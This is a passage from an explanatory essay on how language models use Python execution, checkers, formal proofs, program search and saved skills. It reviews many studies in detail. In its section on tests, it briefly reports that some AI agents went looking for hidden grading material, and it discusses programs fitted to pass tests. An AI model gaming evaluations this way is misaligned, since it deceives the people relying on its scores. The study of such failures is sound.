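On Omni-MATH, eight attempts with Python did as well as 256 attempts without it. With 256 attempts each, the model with Python solved 79 problems (15.4%) that the text-only model never solved, and missed 9 (1.8%) that the text-only model solved. On AIME, the differences at 256 attempts are only two and three problems.

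The two models in this table were trained differently. The text-only model is Qwen3-8B as released, while the model that uses Python was trained further on 10,000 problems. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version on those problems, but they show its results only in a graph of average accuracy and left it out of the pass@k comparison. The gap in the table therefore combines the effects of Python and the extra training, and does not show how much Python contributed.

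Two studies suggest that Python contributed a good deal, at least at large k. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on text-only models mostly improves the first attempt, and that the untrained model can catch up or overtake given enough attempts. If that holds here, the extra practice may explain much of the gap at k = 1 but little of it at k = 256. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports modest effects for models that had tools both before and after training. Among questions that compare two things, there were five that the model could solve only after training and one that was no longer solvable. Training made no difference on a mathematics test that the training data didn't cover.

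Code also helps models that have had no such training. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that received hints to use code. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved 36% of the training samples in at least one attempt with code but in none of its attempts in words. Some of that is bound to be luck, since one success is enough to count.

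The cleanest comparison comes from a different task, in which models judge other models' answers. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained some judges with code execution and others without it, on the same data. The judges with code were more accurate on reasoning and on checking whether an answer followed instructions, while the text-only judges were slightly better on chat and safety.

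Lin and Xu also asked whether Python helps only with problems that are mostly calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro score each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract, no useful computation) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves it). The gap was largest for the most computational problems, but even on problems scored 2.5 or lower, the model with Python was ahead by about 9 points at k = 256. Lin and Xu conclude that the interpreter is more than a calculator. That seems right, although the unequal training affects this number too. Every problem in the set also has a final answer that software can grade, and a model can sometimes find such an answer by experiment without understanding why it is correct.

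### Three uses of code

Lin and Xu read through the model's solutions and found three ways in which it used Python. They print an example of each.

**Turning an insight into a computation.** One problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ. All its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, can such a polygon exist? The model set x = a/(a + b) and worked out in words that the angles at the centre of the circle require

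m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

The model then wrote a program that checks all 10,000 pairs for a solution between 0 and 1 other than x = ½, by testing whether the difference between the two sides changes sign. The program printed 940, which is correct.

According to Lin and Xu, strategies like this search through 10,000 pairs are far too long for any practical context window without a tool. That may be true of the search, but the problem also has a short solution by hand. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side goes from nπ/6 to mπ/6. It must pass through π if one of m and n is below 6 and the other is above 6, and a little calculus rules out all other pairs. That leaves 2 × 5 × 94 = 940 pairs. Because it used the program, the model didn't have to find this argument.

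**Exploring.** In another problem, the task is to find the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of the polynomials pz³ + 2qz² + 2rz + s and qz³ + 2pz² + 2sz + r has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. With p = q = r = s = 1, the model found that the largest ratio |b|/|a| among the roots is √3. It used Python to compute the roots for several other choices, found that the largest ratio was always greater than √3, and returned to algebra to show that √3 is the answer.

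The answer is correct. Lin and Xu describe the last step as a "rigorous algebraic proof", but the argument they print is wrong. It concludes that every non-real root of the first polynomial has a ratio of at least √3. But when p = 1, q = 1.5, r = 1.505 and s = 1.01, the roots are −1 and −1 ± 0.1i, and the ratio is 0.1. A correct proof has to use both polynomials. The model found the right number through its experiments, and grading by final answer gives it full credit despite the faulty proof, which is a reason for caution about the 9-point gain on abstract problems.

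In one geometry problem, a language model was given the lengths of three segments in a triangle and had to find the perimeter of a second triangle. It chose coordinates, worked out a plan in words, and used Python for the long series of vector calculations. A person could do these by hand with a calculator, but using Python makes it less likely that an arithmetic slip partway through will ruin the answer.

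### Calculator-style and algorithmic code

Xu and colleagues, whose factorial example ended in an overflow error, similarly distinguish two styles of code. In calculator-style code, the model reasons in words and uses Python for individual calculations or checks. In algorithmic code, it writes a program to solve the whole problem. They argue that models often fail because they pick the wrong style for the problem.

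The factorial problem worked in calculator style. The opposite was true when the task was to find the first 10-digit prime number in the decimals of π. A model that used Python as a calculator checked the first ten digits, asked for more, and eventually ran out of context. A program that moved along the decimals one digit at a time found 5926535897. This number starts at the fourth decimal place, so a search that jumps ten digits at a time steps right over it. (The labels in the paper's own illustration don't match its definitions, and seem to be the wrong way round.)

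Xu and colleagues used two rounds of training to teach a small model this choice. A stronger model solved each training problem in both styles and marked the better solution. Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that the second round raised accuracy on AIME24 from 26.7% to 50.0%, but in their results those figures are the share of answers that contained code. The share that both contained code and were correct rose from 6.6% to 26.7%, or from two problems to eight.

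The model got 2 of its 8 coded answers right before the preference training and 8 of 15 afterwards, a clear improvement for such a small model. It is hard to say whether this came from better choices of style, because the same training might also have improved the code itself.

### Running the code or only imagining the run

When a model solves a problem with Python, two things change. It writes its reasoning as code, and a computer executes that code exactly. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two. They had six models solve 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and route planning, with three runs per problem. Each model worked in three ways:

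- **In words.** The instructions forbade code.
- **With simulated code.** The model wrote a Python program and then worked through it in text to get the answer.
- **With executed code.** The researchers ran the same program in Python.

Accuracy was 17.21% in words, 17.37% with simulated code and 48.84% with executed code. The difference between words and simulated code is too small to distinguish from zero. Executing the code instead of simulating it raised accuracy by 31.47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29.20 to 33.71).

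The gain breaks down neatly. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it. Let e be the share of those cases in which the model's own simulation goes wrong, and let r be the share of the other cases in which the simulation is right anyway. Then

error(simulated) − error(executed) = P(C) × e − P(not C) × r.

The model wrote a correct program but failed to follow it in 33.08% of all cases, and it reasoned its way to the right answer despite writing a bad program in only 1.61%.

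On a group of hard optimization problems, including finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, accuracy rose from 16.8% when the model simulated the code in words to 69.7% when Python ran it. This is strong evidence that, for problems of this kind, most of the benefit comes from the interpreter. It also fits the argument about token budgets, since a model simulating code has to write out steps that Python runs without using any tokens.

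The absolute scores are less reliable. All three methods scored zero on ten of the 40 tasks, including some sorting and scheduling tasks. Python can easily sort a list, so these zeros probably come from unclear instructions or strict grading, and they lower every average.

The six models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also well behind the best of 2026. On a smaller set of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.57% in words, 41.43% with simulated code and 54.01% with executed code, a much smaller gain than the six models showed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.73%, 73.42% and 77.54%, but these percentages come from 330, 158 and 138 answers respectively. It gave 174 correct answers in words and 107 with executed code, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against executing code.

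Tong and colleagues argue that code is at least as good as prose for expressing reasoning. They prove this for a simple linear model, but they assume that prose contains the same useful content as code plus some irrelevant variation in wording, which is most of the conclusion. As a practical test, they translated programs back into prose and gave the result to a model as a hint. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 32.7% without a hint, 50.0% with the best translated prose and 55.7% with the model's own prose. Either the code had left out something useful or the translation lost it.

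### How programs go wrong

Tong and colleagues also classified the failures of executed code. About 9% of the failed programs had syntax errors, 12% crashed and 9% exceeded the time limit. The remaining 70% ran to the end and produced a wrong answer. The researchers attributed many of these to programs written for the wrong specification, an error no interpreter can detect.

Suppose a user asks how many Fridays fall on the 13th from 2020 to 2030. A program that loops over `range(2020, 2030)` stops at the end of 2029, because Python leaves out the last number, and prints 16. If the user meant to include 2030, the answer is 18. The code correctly answers a slightly different question, and the output doesn't show this. Exact execution can make the mistake more convincing, since a number from a computer looks more reliable than an estimate in words.

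A program that takes few tokens to write can still take too long to run. One that tries every round trip through 20 cities needs only a few lines, but it has to check about 6 × 10^16 trips, which would take around 190 years at ten million a second. A better-known algorithm needs roughly 400 million steps, which would take less than a minute at that rate, but the model has to recall that algorithm or derive it. Among the six models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most trouble with slow programs, and 32% of its failed programs ran out of time.

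Models also call tools when they don't need them. *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists excessive calls among the common faults, along with too few calls and overthinking after a tool returns its result.

One of Lin and Xu's experiments suggests that extra calls to Python can achieve little. They wanted their model to use Python earlier, to explore the problem, and first added a bonus for early code to the reward, but training collapsed. Their training method scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. When all of them are correct, only the bonus distinguishes them, and about half get a penalty for calling Python later than average. Lin and Xu then applied the bonus after that comparison and capped it, so that a correct answer always kept a positive score.

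This worked as intended. The first call came after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard AIME25 problem, the median number of calls rose from 2 to 13. But overall accuracy on AIME25 stayed the same, within the margin of error.

### Claude's scores with and without tools

Developers sometimes publish scores for the same model with and without tools, which avoids the problem of unequal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with the same weights, includes several such pairs from September 2026. The ArXivMath result is for Mythos 5.1 and the others are for Fable 5.1.

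| Test | Task | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | Research-level mathematics | 91.33% | 93.88% |
| Chartography | Reading specialized charts | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| BenchCAD | Writing code for a 3D part from pictures of it | 0.437 | 0.843 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about professional documents | 85.4% | 85.1% |

The mathematics gain on ArXivMath was only five answers out of 196, from four runs on each of 49 problems. Anthropic warns that the training data may have included some of the papers the problems came from. Evidently, either the model does most of the mathematics at this level without help, or the problems need insight more than calculation.

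The large gains are in work with images. For the last three tests in the table, the tools were a sandbox containing the files and a separate tool for cropping images, so the scores don't isolate the effect of code execution. Still, a program could help with a chart, for instance by measuring the position of a line in pixels. BenchCAD measures the overlap between the part the model designed and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The model writes a program with or without tools, but it needs the tools to run the program and compare the resulting shape with the pictures. On GDP.pdf, which mostly tests reading long documents, tools made no real difference.

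These gaps can close quickly as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, that model scores 73.4% on Chartography without tools, compared with 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

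## Checking an answer by running it

A program can also check an answer that the model reached in some other way. Checking sometimes takes as much work as finding the answer, but for some problems it takes almost none. If a checker (a program that accepts or rejects proposed answers) is reliable and takes little compute, a developer can let a model try many times and keep an attempt that passes.

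### The factors of RSA-896

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. RSA-896 is one such product, 896 bits (270 decimal digits) long, which RSA Laboratories published as a challenge. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists its two factors, found with Claude on September 19, 2026. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

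Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the factors. Each has 135 digits, so long multiplication takes 18,225 single-digit products. Python multiplies them in well under a millisecond, and finding them took around a trillion times as long.

Part of the check is easy by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. This is a weak check, because about one in 400 random pairs of numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 would also pass. Multiplying the full factors would catch any wrong pair, however Weis and Claude found it. A bug in their software could have wasted the ten days, but it could not have made a wrong pair multiply to the right number.

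The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens as the numbers grow. Ivezic (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that many systems use 2,048-bit RSA numbers, which conventional computers still cannot factor. If someone found the factors of one, checking them would take only about five times as many digit products as for RSA-896.

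Other problems have no such shortcut. The only full check on the digit sum of 2^1000 is to calculate it again. A quicker, partial check uses the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For 2^1000 that remainder is 7. The correct sum, 1366, also leaves 7, while the earlier estimate of 1359 leaves 0, so it must be wrong. One wrong answer in nine would still pass this check. For a round trip through 20 cities, a program can instantly add up the length of a proposed route, but the total doesn't show whether a shorter route exists.

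### Fifty attempts at a hard problem

Suppose a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, and a perfect checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 0.05 chance of being right, the chance that at least one of k = 50 independent attempts is right is about 92%. With 90 attempts, it rises to 99%. A model that is usually wrong on a single attempt can therefore usually solve the problem over many attempts, provided that there is a way to recognize the right answer.

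Now suppose the checker also accepts 2% of wrong answers. In 1,000 attempts the model produces 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones, and 19 of the wrong ones pass. Of the 69 accepted answers, 50 are right, or about 72%. In general, if the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This expression does not contain k, so more attempts don't make an accepted answer more reliable. A user who takes the first accepted answer in up to 50 attempts gets a right answer 70% of the time, a wrong one 27% of the time and no answer 3% of the time.

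The same checker does much worse on harder problems. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, an accepted answer is right only about 5% of the time. If the model can't solve the problem at all, the checker still has a 64% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 50 attempts.

Rejecting right answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A checker that rejects 30% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one in effect lowers p from 0.05 to 0.035. Fifty attempts then succeed 83% of the time, and 72 attempts restore the original 92%. More attempts can therefore make up for wrong rejections, but no amount of computing removes the limit that wrong acceptances put on accuracy.

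The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Separate attempts that start from the same prompt nearly meet these assumptions, because they differ only in the random choice of tokens. An attempt that builds on the error messages from an earlier one is not independent of it, though the dependence usually helps.

A more common mistake is to put the average success rate over many problems into the formula. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the text-only model solved 35.9% of the Omni-MATH problems in one attempt. If it had a 35.9% chance of solving each problem, it would solve 97% of them within eight attempts. The measured figure was 51.5%, because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. A model that always solves 5% of problems and never solves the rest would still solve only 5% after fifty attempts.

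### From rereading to proof

Having the model reread its own work is the weakest check in common use. The weights that produced an error may well produce it again, and models often make mistakes when they trace a program's steps in words instead of running it.

Tests that the model writes and runs are better than checking by reasoning alone, because the interpreter doesn't skip steps or misadd. They still depend on the model's understanding of the task. Tests written by people remove much of that dependence and can include awkward cases that the model didn't think of. But a wrong program can still pass every test, because any set of tests covers only a finite number of inputs.

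Comparing the output with a known correct answer catches every wrong final answer, as long as the reference is right. This works for training and benchmarks, where someone already has the answer, but not for unsolved questions. It also does not check the reasoning, as with the faulty proof that λ = √3.

The strongest check is a machine-checked proof. The model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) considers this one of the best uses for language models, since made-up steps do no harm when the checker rejects them and the model has to try again. In the formula above, f is practically zero, so an accepted proof is reliable even if only one attempt in a million succeeds.

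Such proofs can be enormous. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and experts spent months checking it. Because a computer checks the Lean proof, a person only needs to confirm that the final statement, a line or two long, is Fermat's theorem.

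This ranking reflects how hard it is for a wrong answer to pass, and is a poor guide to how useful a pass is. A proof that a program never crashes may help its users less than a few good tests of whether it gives the right results.

### Small models that test their own solutions

Kang and colleagues' small models had trouble checking arithmetic in words, so they built T1, a filter that uses code for part of the checking. A small model writes up to 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, then writes a short program to check each one, based on that solution's reasoning. An interpreter runs the programs, and the filter discards any solution that the output shows is wrong. A reward model, trained to score solutions, then rates the rest.

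The method selects the solution y with the highest f(y) × r(y), where f(y) is 1 if the solution passes the filter and 0 if it fails, and r(y) is the reward model's score. In the experiments, Kang and colleagues pooled the scores of solutions with the same final answer. They had first fine-tuned their small models on examples of checking by larger models.

On MATH500, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters outperformed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion when it had the filter. With 16 attempts, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters matched a model three times its size. These comparisons favor the small models somewhat, since each larger model got only one attempt. The effect of the filter is clearer when both sides choose from the same 64 solutions. In that comparison, a 1-billion-parameter judge with the filter picked better solutions than an 8-billion-parameter judge without it.

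The filter also increased the number of tokens used for checking by only about 14%. A solution took 574 tokens on average, the program to check it took 611, and a written assessment by the judge took 4,431.

The gains were largest in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, and on problems of medium difficulty. They were smaller on GSM8K, a set of easier arithmetic problems on which the judges already did well. The filter made the results worse in geometry and on the hardest of the five levels of MATH500.

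Kang and colleagues also prove that, for a checker that makes mistakes, catching more of the wrong answers always makes the selected answer more likely to be right, in a simplified setting where half of all attempts are right. But the theorem assumes that the share of right answers accepted stays the same, while a real filter also permanently rejects some of them. If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then with many attempts the selected answer is right 90% of the time. A filter that discards half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones leaves that figure at 90%. The filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The losses in geometry suggest that it sometimes did the opposite, perhaps because a small model can't easily turn a geometric argument into code.

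### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Google's OSS-Fuzz project looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A run that finds no crash shows only that the program didn't crash on those inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into proofs covering every input up to a certain size.

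Claude wrote proofs for 123 libraries after repairing bugs in some of them, including bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs through which OSS-Fuzz feeds data to a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all.

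Experts have verified software for decades, but slowly. Verifying the operating system kernel seL4 took them about 20 person-years. Counts of Claude's output range from 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*) to a billion lines of Rocq (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). People could not feasibly review either amount, so this kind of work is practical only because the proof checker does the reviewing.

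The guarantee is too narrow to show that the libraries are safe in general. It applies to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and most computers use other processors. It covers only code that the 239 entry points reach. It also concerns only crashes, so an image library that produced the wrong image every time would satisfy it as long as it exited normally.

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further in *AlphaProof Code*, proving security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. People guided one agent in writing the specifications, which state what the software must do, and other agents searched for proofs on their own. The result was about 6.5 million lines of Lean. It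 depends on 26,000 lines whose correctness the kernel can't check, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Those lines are 0.4% of the total, but they are still much more to get right than the statement of Fermat's theorem.

### Searching for better programs

A checker that gives a score instead of a yes or no can guide a search. Suppose a good program differs from the starting one by ten improvements, and each attempt at an improvement works 5% of the time. The chance of getting all ten at once is about one in ten trillion. But if the evaluator, the software that scores each program, gives a higher score for each improvement, the search can keep each one before trying for the next. That takes about 20 attempts per improvement, or 200 in all. The formula for independent attempts no longer applies, because each attempt builds on the best earlier ones.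 The method fails when a necessary change lowers the score before a later one raises it.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, an early success from Google DeepMind. The software shows a language model, whose weights stay fixed, some of the best programs so far and asks for a better one. An evaluator then runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the collection if it works.

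One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem in eight dimensions. The task is to choose as many as possible of the 6,561 points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three on a line, where lines wrap around from 2 to 0. FunSearch wrote a function that ranks the points, and a fixed routine added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. It reached 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. The search needed on the order of a million programs, but checking the result takes only one pass through 130,816 pairs of points, because any two points determine the third on their line.

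AlphaEvolve, introduced by Novikov and colleagues in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery* (2025), could edit whole files, while FunSearch rewrote a single function. It also needed to generate only thousands of programs instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best method that could also be applied repeatedly to larger matrices had needed 49. A program checks the new method by expanding its formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve also improved how Google assigns jobs to machines in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. There was no exact check for that result, so it was evaluated with simulations and measurements.

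A 2026 successor, TTT-Discover, changes the model's weights as well. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to an open model while it searched for a solution to a single problem, using the evaluator's scores as rewards. One problem, posed by Paul Erdős, asks how to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs too often. Mathematicians measure a solution by a constant, and lower is better. The best human result was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had reached 0.380924. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Each problem cost a few hundred dollars to run.

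These are small gains on problems chosen because a program can score the answers. A question such as "which proof would teach us the most?" has no such evaluator, so the method can't be used on it.

### What a checker cannot settle

A checker compares an answer with a written requirement, which may not be what anybody wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a case where an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software packages into Lean and look for problems, which led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that a run like this doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a proof about a formal model holds only for that model and its assumptions. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for a company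 that sells verification services, so this conclusion is convenient for them, but the black-square example suggests they are right.

Many requirements are not written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break a program's implicit rules. Suppose an online shop lets a customer order minus three chairs and pays the customer the price. The software runs normally, so a tool that looks for crashes would miss the bug. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model that reads the code can roughly infer what a shop is for, but the checking then relies partly on the model's judgement again, which is unreliable.

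**Errors shared by the code and its tests.** The program that counted Fridays the 13th left out 2030. If the model had understood the question to exclude that year, its own test would exclude it too, and the program would pass. A test by a colleague who meant to include 2030 would catch the mistake. If two checkers each accept 2% of wrong answers and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 0.04% of wrong answers, and an answer that passes both in the earlier example is right 99% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, that figure stays at 72%, as it was with one checker.

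**Answers fitted to the test.** A function that is supposed to sort any list can pass three tests by storing the three expected outputs. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that keeps the attempts that pass also keeps wrong ones that happen to pass, and a longer search finds more of them. Developers therefore keep some tests hidden, although in 2026 some of OpenAI's agents went looking for the grading material itself.

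### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes the tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after human reviewers removed problems with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

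In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tests remained in the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. In 18.8%, they checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

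OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 problems alone are 16% of the set. A model that fixed every bug properly could lose up to 16 points, unless it guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them. OpenAI found that leading models, including its own, could reproduce some of the original repairs, which had been public for years. A high score could therefore reflect memory of the answers as well as programming skill.

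The tests also pass changes that the projects would not want. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but didn't meet the project's standards for readable code, which the tests don't measure.

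## Saving code for later use and the meaning of self-extension

A model can save a program that has passed its checks and reuse it in later answers without writing and testing it again. Self-extension means that a model adds code, notes or tools that change what it can do later, while its weights stay the same.

### Five places to keep a result

A program that computes the digit sum of 2^1000 holds the number's 302 digits in a variable while it runs. The model could also save the program as a function that accepts any base and exponent, and call it later in the same task. It could put the function in a library for other tasks, or edit its surrounding software to send every question about digit sums to that function. Finally, a developer could train the model on thousands of digit sums.

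| What changes | How long the change lasts | Self-extension? |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | One run of a program | No |
| A file in the sandbox | One task | Yes |
| A library | Many tasks | Yes |
| The program that surrounds the model | Until the next edit | Yes |
| The weights | Until the next training | No, this is retraining |

Self-extension usually requires saving a file, because a variable normally disappears when its program ends. Some sandboxes keep the interpreter running between tool calls, however, and a variable that survives from one call to the next does the same job as a file. What the model saves must also change what it can do next, which a chart saved for a user does not. The model must make the change itself, so a function that a person adds to the sandbox doesn't count as self-extension, even though it extends the model.

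Self-extension covers files, libraries and changes to the software around the model. These affect which text reaches the model and what happens to its output. Training changes the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token, even in texts unrelated to digit sums. It therefore counts as retraining, even if the model wrote and started the training script. TTT-Discover went beyond self-extension because it trained a model while searching for a solution.

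### Notes on unfamiliar tools

A model can extend itself within a single task by writing notes. Hallinan and colleagues tested whether models can work out what an undocumented tool does by using it. They took ordinary functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, gave them meaningless names and deleted their documentation. In their method, ToolObserver, a model first attempts the task. An editor model, which is not given the right answer, then reads the record of calls, results and error messages and rewrites the tools' descriptions. The cycle repeats until the editor makes no further changes, which took two to four rounds on average.

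In one version of the test, GPT-5 had descriptions of the functions but not of their parameters. At first it solved nothing, because it kept calling the functions without any input. With its notes, it solved 86% of the problems, compared with 95% with the original documentation. When it started without the function descriptions too, it solved 80%. An earlier method that tries out each tool separately reached 44%.

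Notes helped less in the harder tests, where the tools stayed the same across many tasks and the editor could learn from training examples with known outcomes. In one test, GPT-5 played chess by choosing an engine for each move from a set in which each engine specialized in one phase of the game. It chose the best engine 23.5% of the time without notes, 40.1% with notes and 64.4% with accurate documentation.

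In another chess test, the engines differed only in strength, so the right policy was to use the strongest one every time. With accurate documentation, GPT-5 did that. With its own notes, it chose the strongest engine only 29.1% of the time, up from 24.9%. The notes were probably at fault, because they described the weakest engine as good at spotting immediate tactical gains and the strongest as ideal for complex strategic play. A model that followed them would keep choosing a weak engine in tactical positions, although Hallinan and colleagues present these descriptions as learning the nuances of the tools. GPT-5's playing strength did improve with its notes, from a rating of 1572 to 1756, but accurate documentation raised it to 2341.

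Developers can also train models to test tools before relying on them. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on solutions in which a stronger model does this, and then applied reinforcement learning. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 66.4% of the tasks in their main benchmark, compared with 61.5% when its training examples left out the tool tests. On ToolHop, a benchmark from outside the training data, the full training raised its score from 16.7% to 37.4%.

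This training stores only the habit of trying out tools in the model's weights. What the model learns about a particular tool stays in the context window, so it has to try the tool again next time unless something saves the result. Gao and colleagues warn that these trials can do harm when an unfamiliar tool has side effects, such as modifying data.

### Skill libraries

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early library. The system used GPT-4 to play the computer game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 generated tasks, wrote a program for each one and revised it in response to error messages and events in the game. When a second instance of GPT-4 classified a task as complete, the software saved the program with a short description. For each new task, the software searched these descriptions and put the five most relevant programs into the context window,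 so that new programs could build on old ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as competing systems. Much of that came from its other parts, including the way it chose tasks, but without the library it made less progress in the later stages. The library made little difference to simple goals such as stone tools, which took 11 rounds with it and 9 without. It helped more when the researchers moved Voyager to a new world and set four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, a diamond pickaxe took 19 rounds instead of 36, and a bucket of lava took 21 instead of 27. Voyager still succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so the main benefit was speed. The library also helped AutoGPT, a separate system, which failed all 12 attempts without it and succeeded in 4 with it. These numbers are rough because each task was attempted only three times.

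In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023), Cai, Wang and colleagues saved tools mainly to cut costs. For each of six types of problem, GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three examples and tested it on three more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, then only had to turn each new problem into a call to that function. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 240 problems of each type.

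| Problem | GPT-3.5, no tool | GPT-3.5, saved tool | GPT-4, no tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting five objects in order | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Completing a sequence of brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

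These gains come largely from running code, and would probably have been much smaller compared with a model that wrote a new program for every problem. Saving the function meant paying GPT-4 to write it only once and then using it many times. It also gave GPT-3.5 programs that it could not write itself. On three of the six problem types, GPT-3.5 failed in all five attempts to make a working tool, usually because its function worked only on the examples.

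By 2026, developers had moved from single functions to "skills". In the format Anthropic introduced in 2025, a skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference material. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million published skills and tested some chosen for their quality on 87 professional tasks, using 18 combinations of a model and surrounding software. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. That probably overstates their value for ordinary work, because the reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

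The contributors supplied those skills, so using them is not self-extension. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to self-extension, in which models wrote their own skills. They told a model to read a task and write skills for it, but not to solve it. The same model then attempted the task in a new session with only those skills.

| Software and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Supplied skills |
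|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

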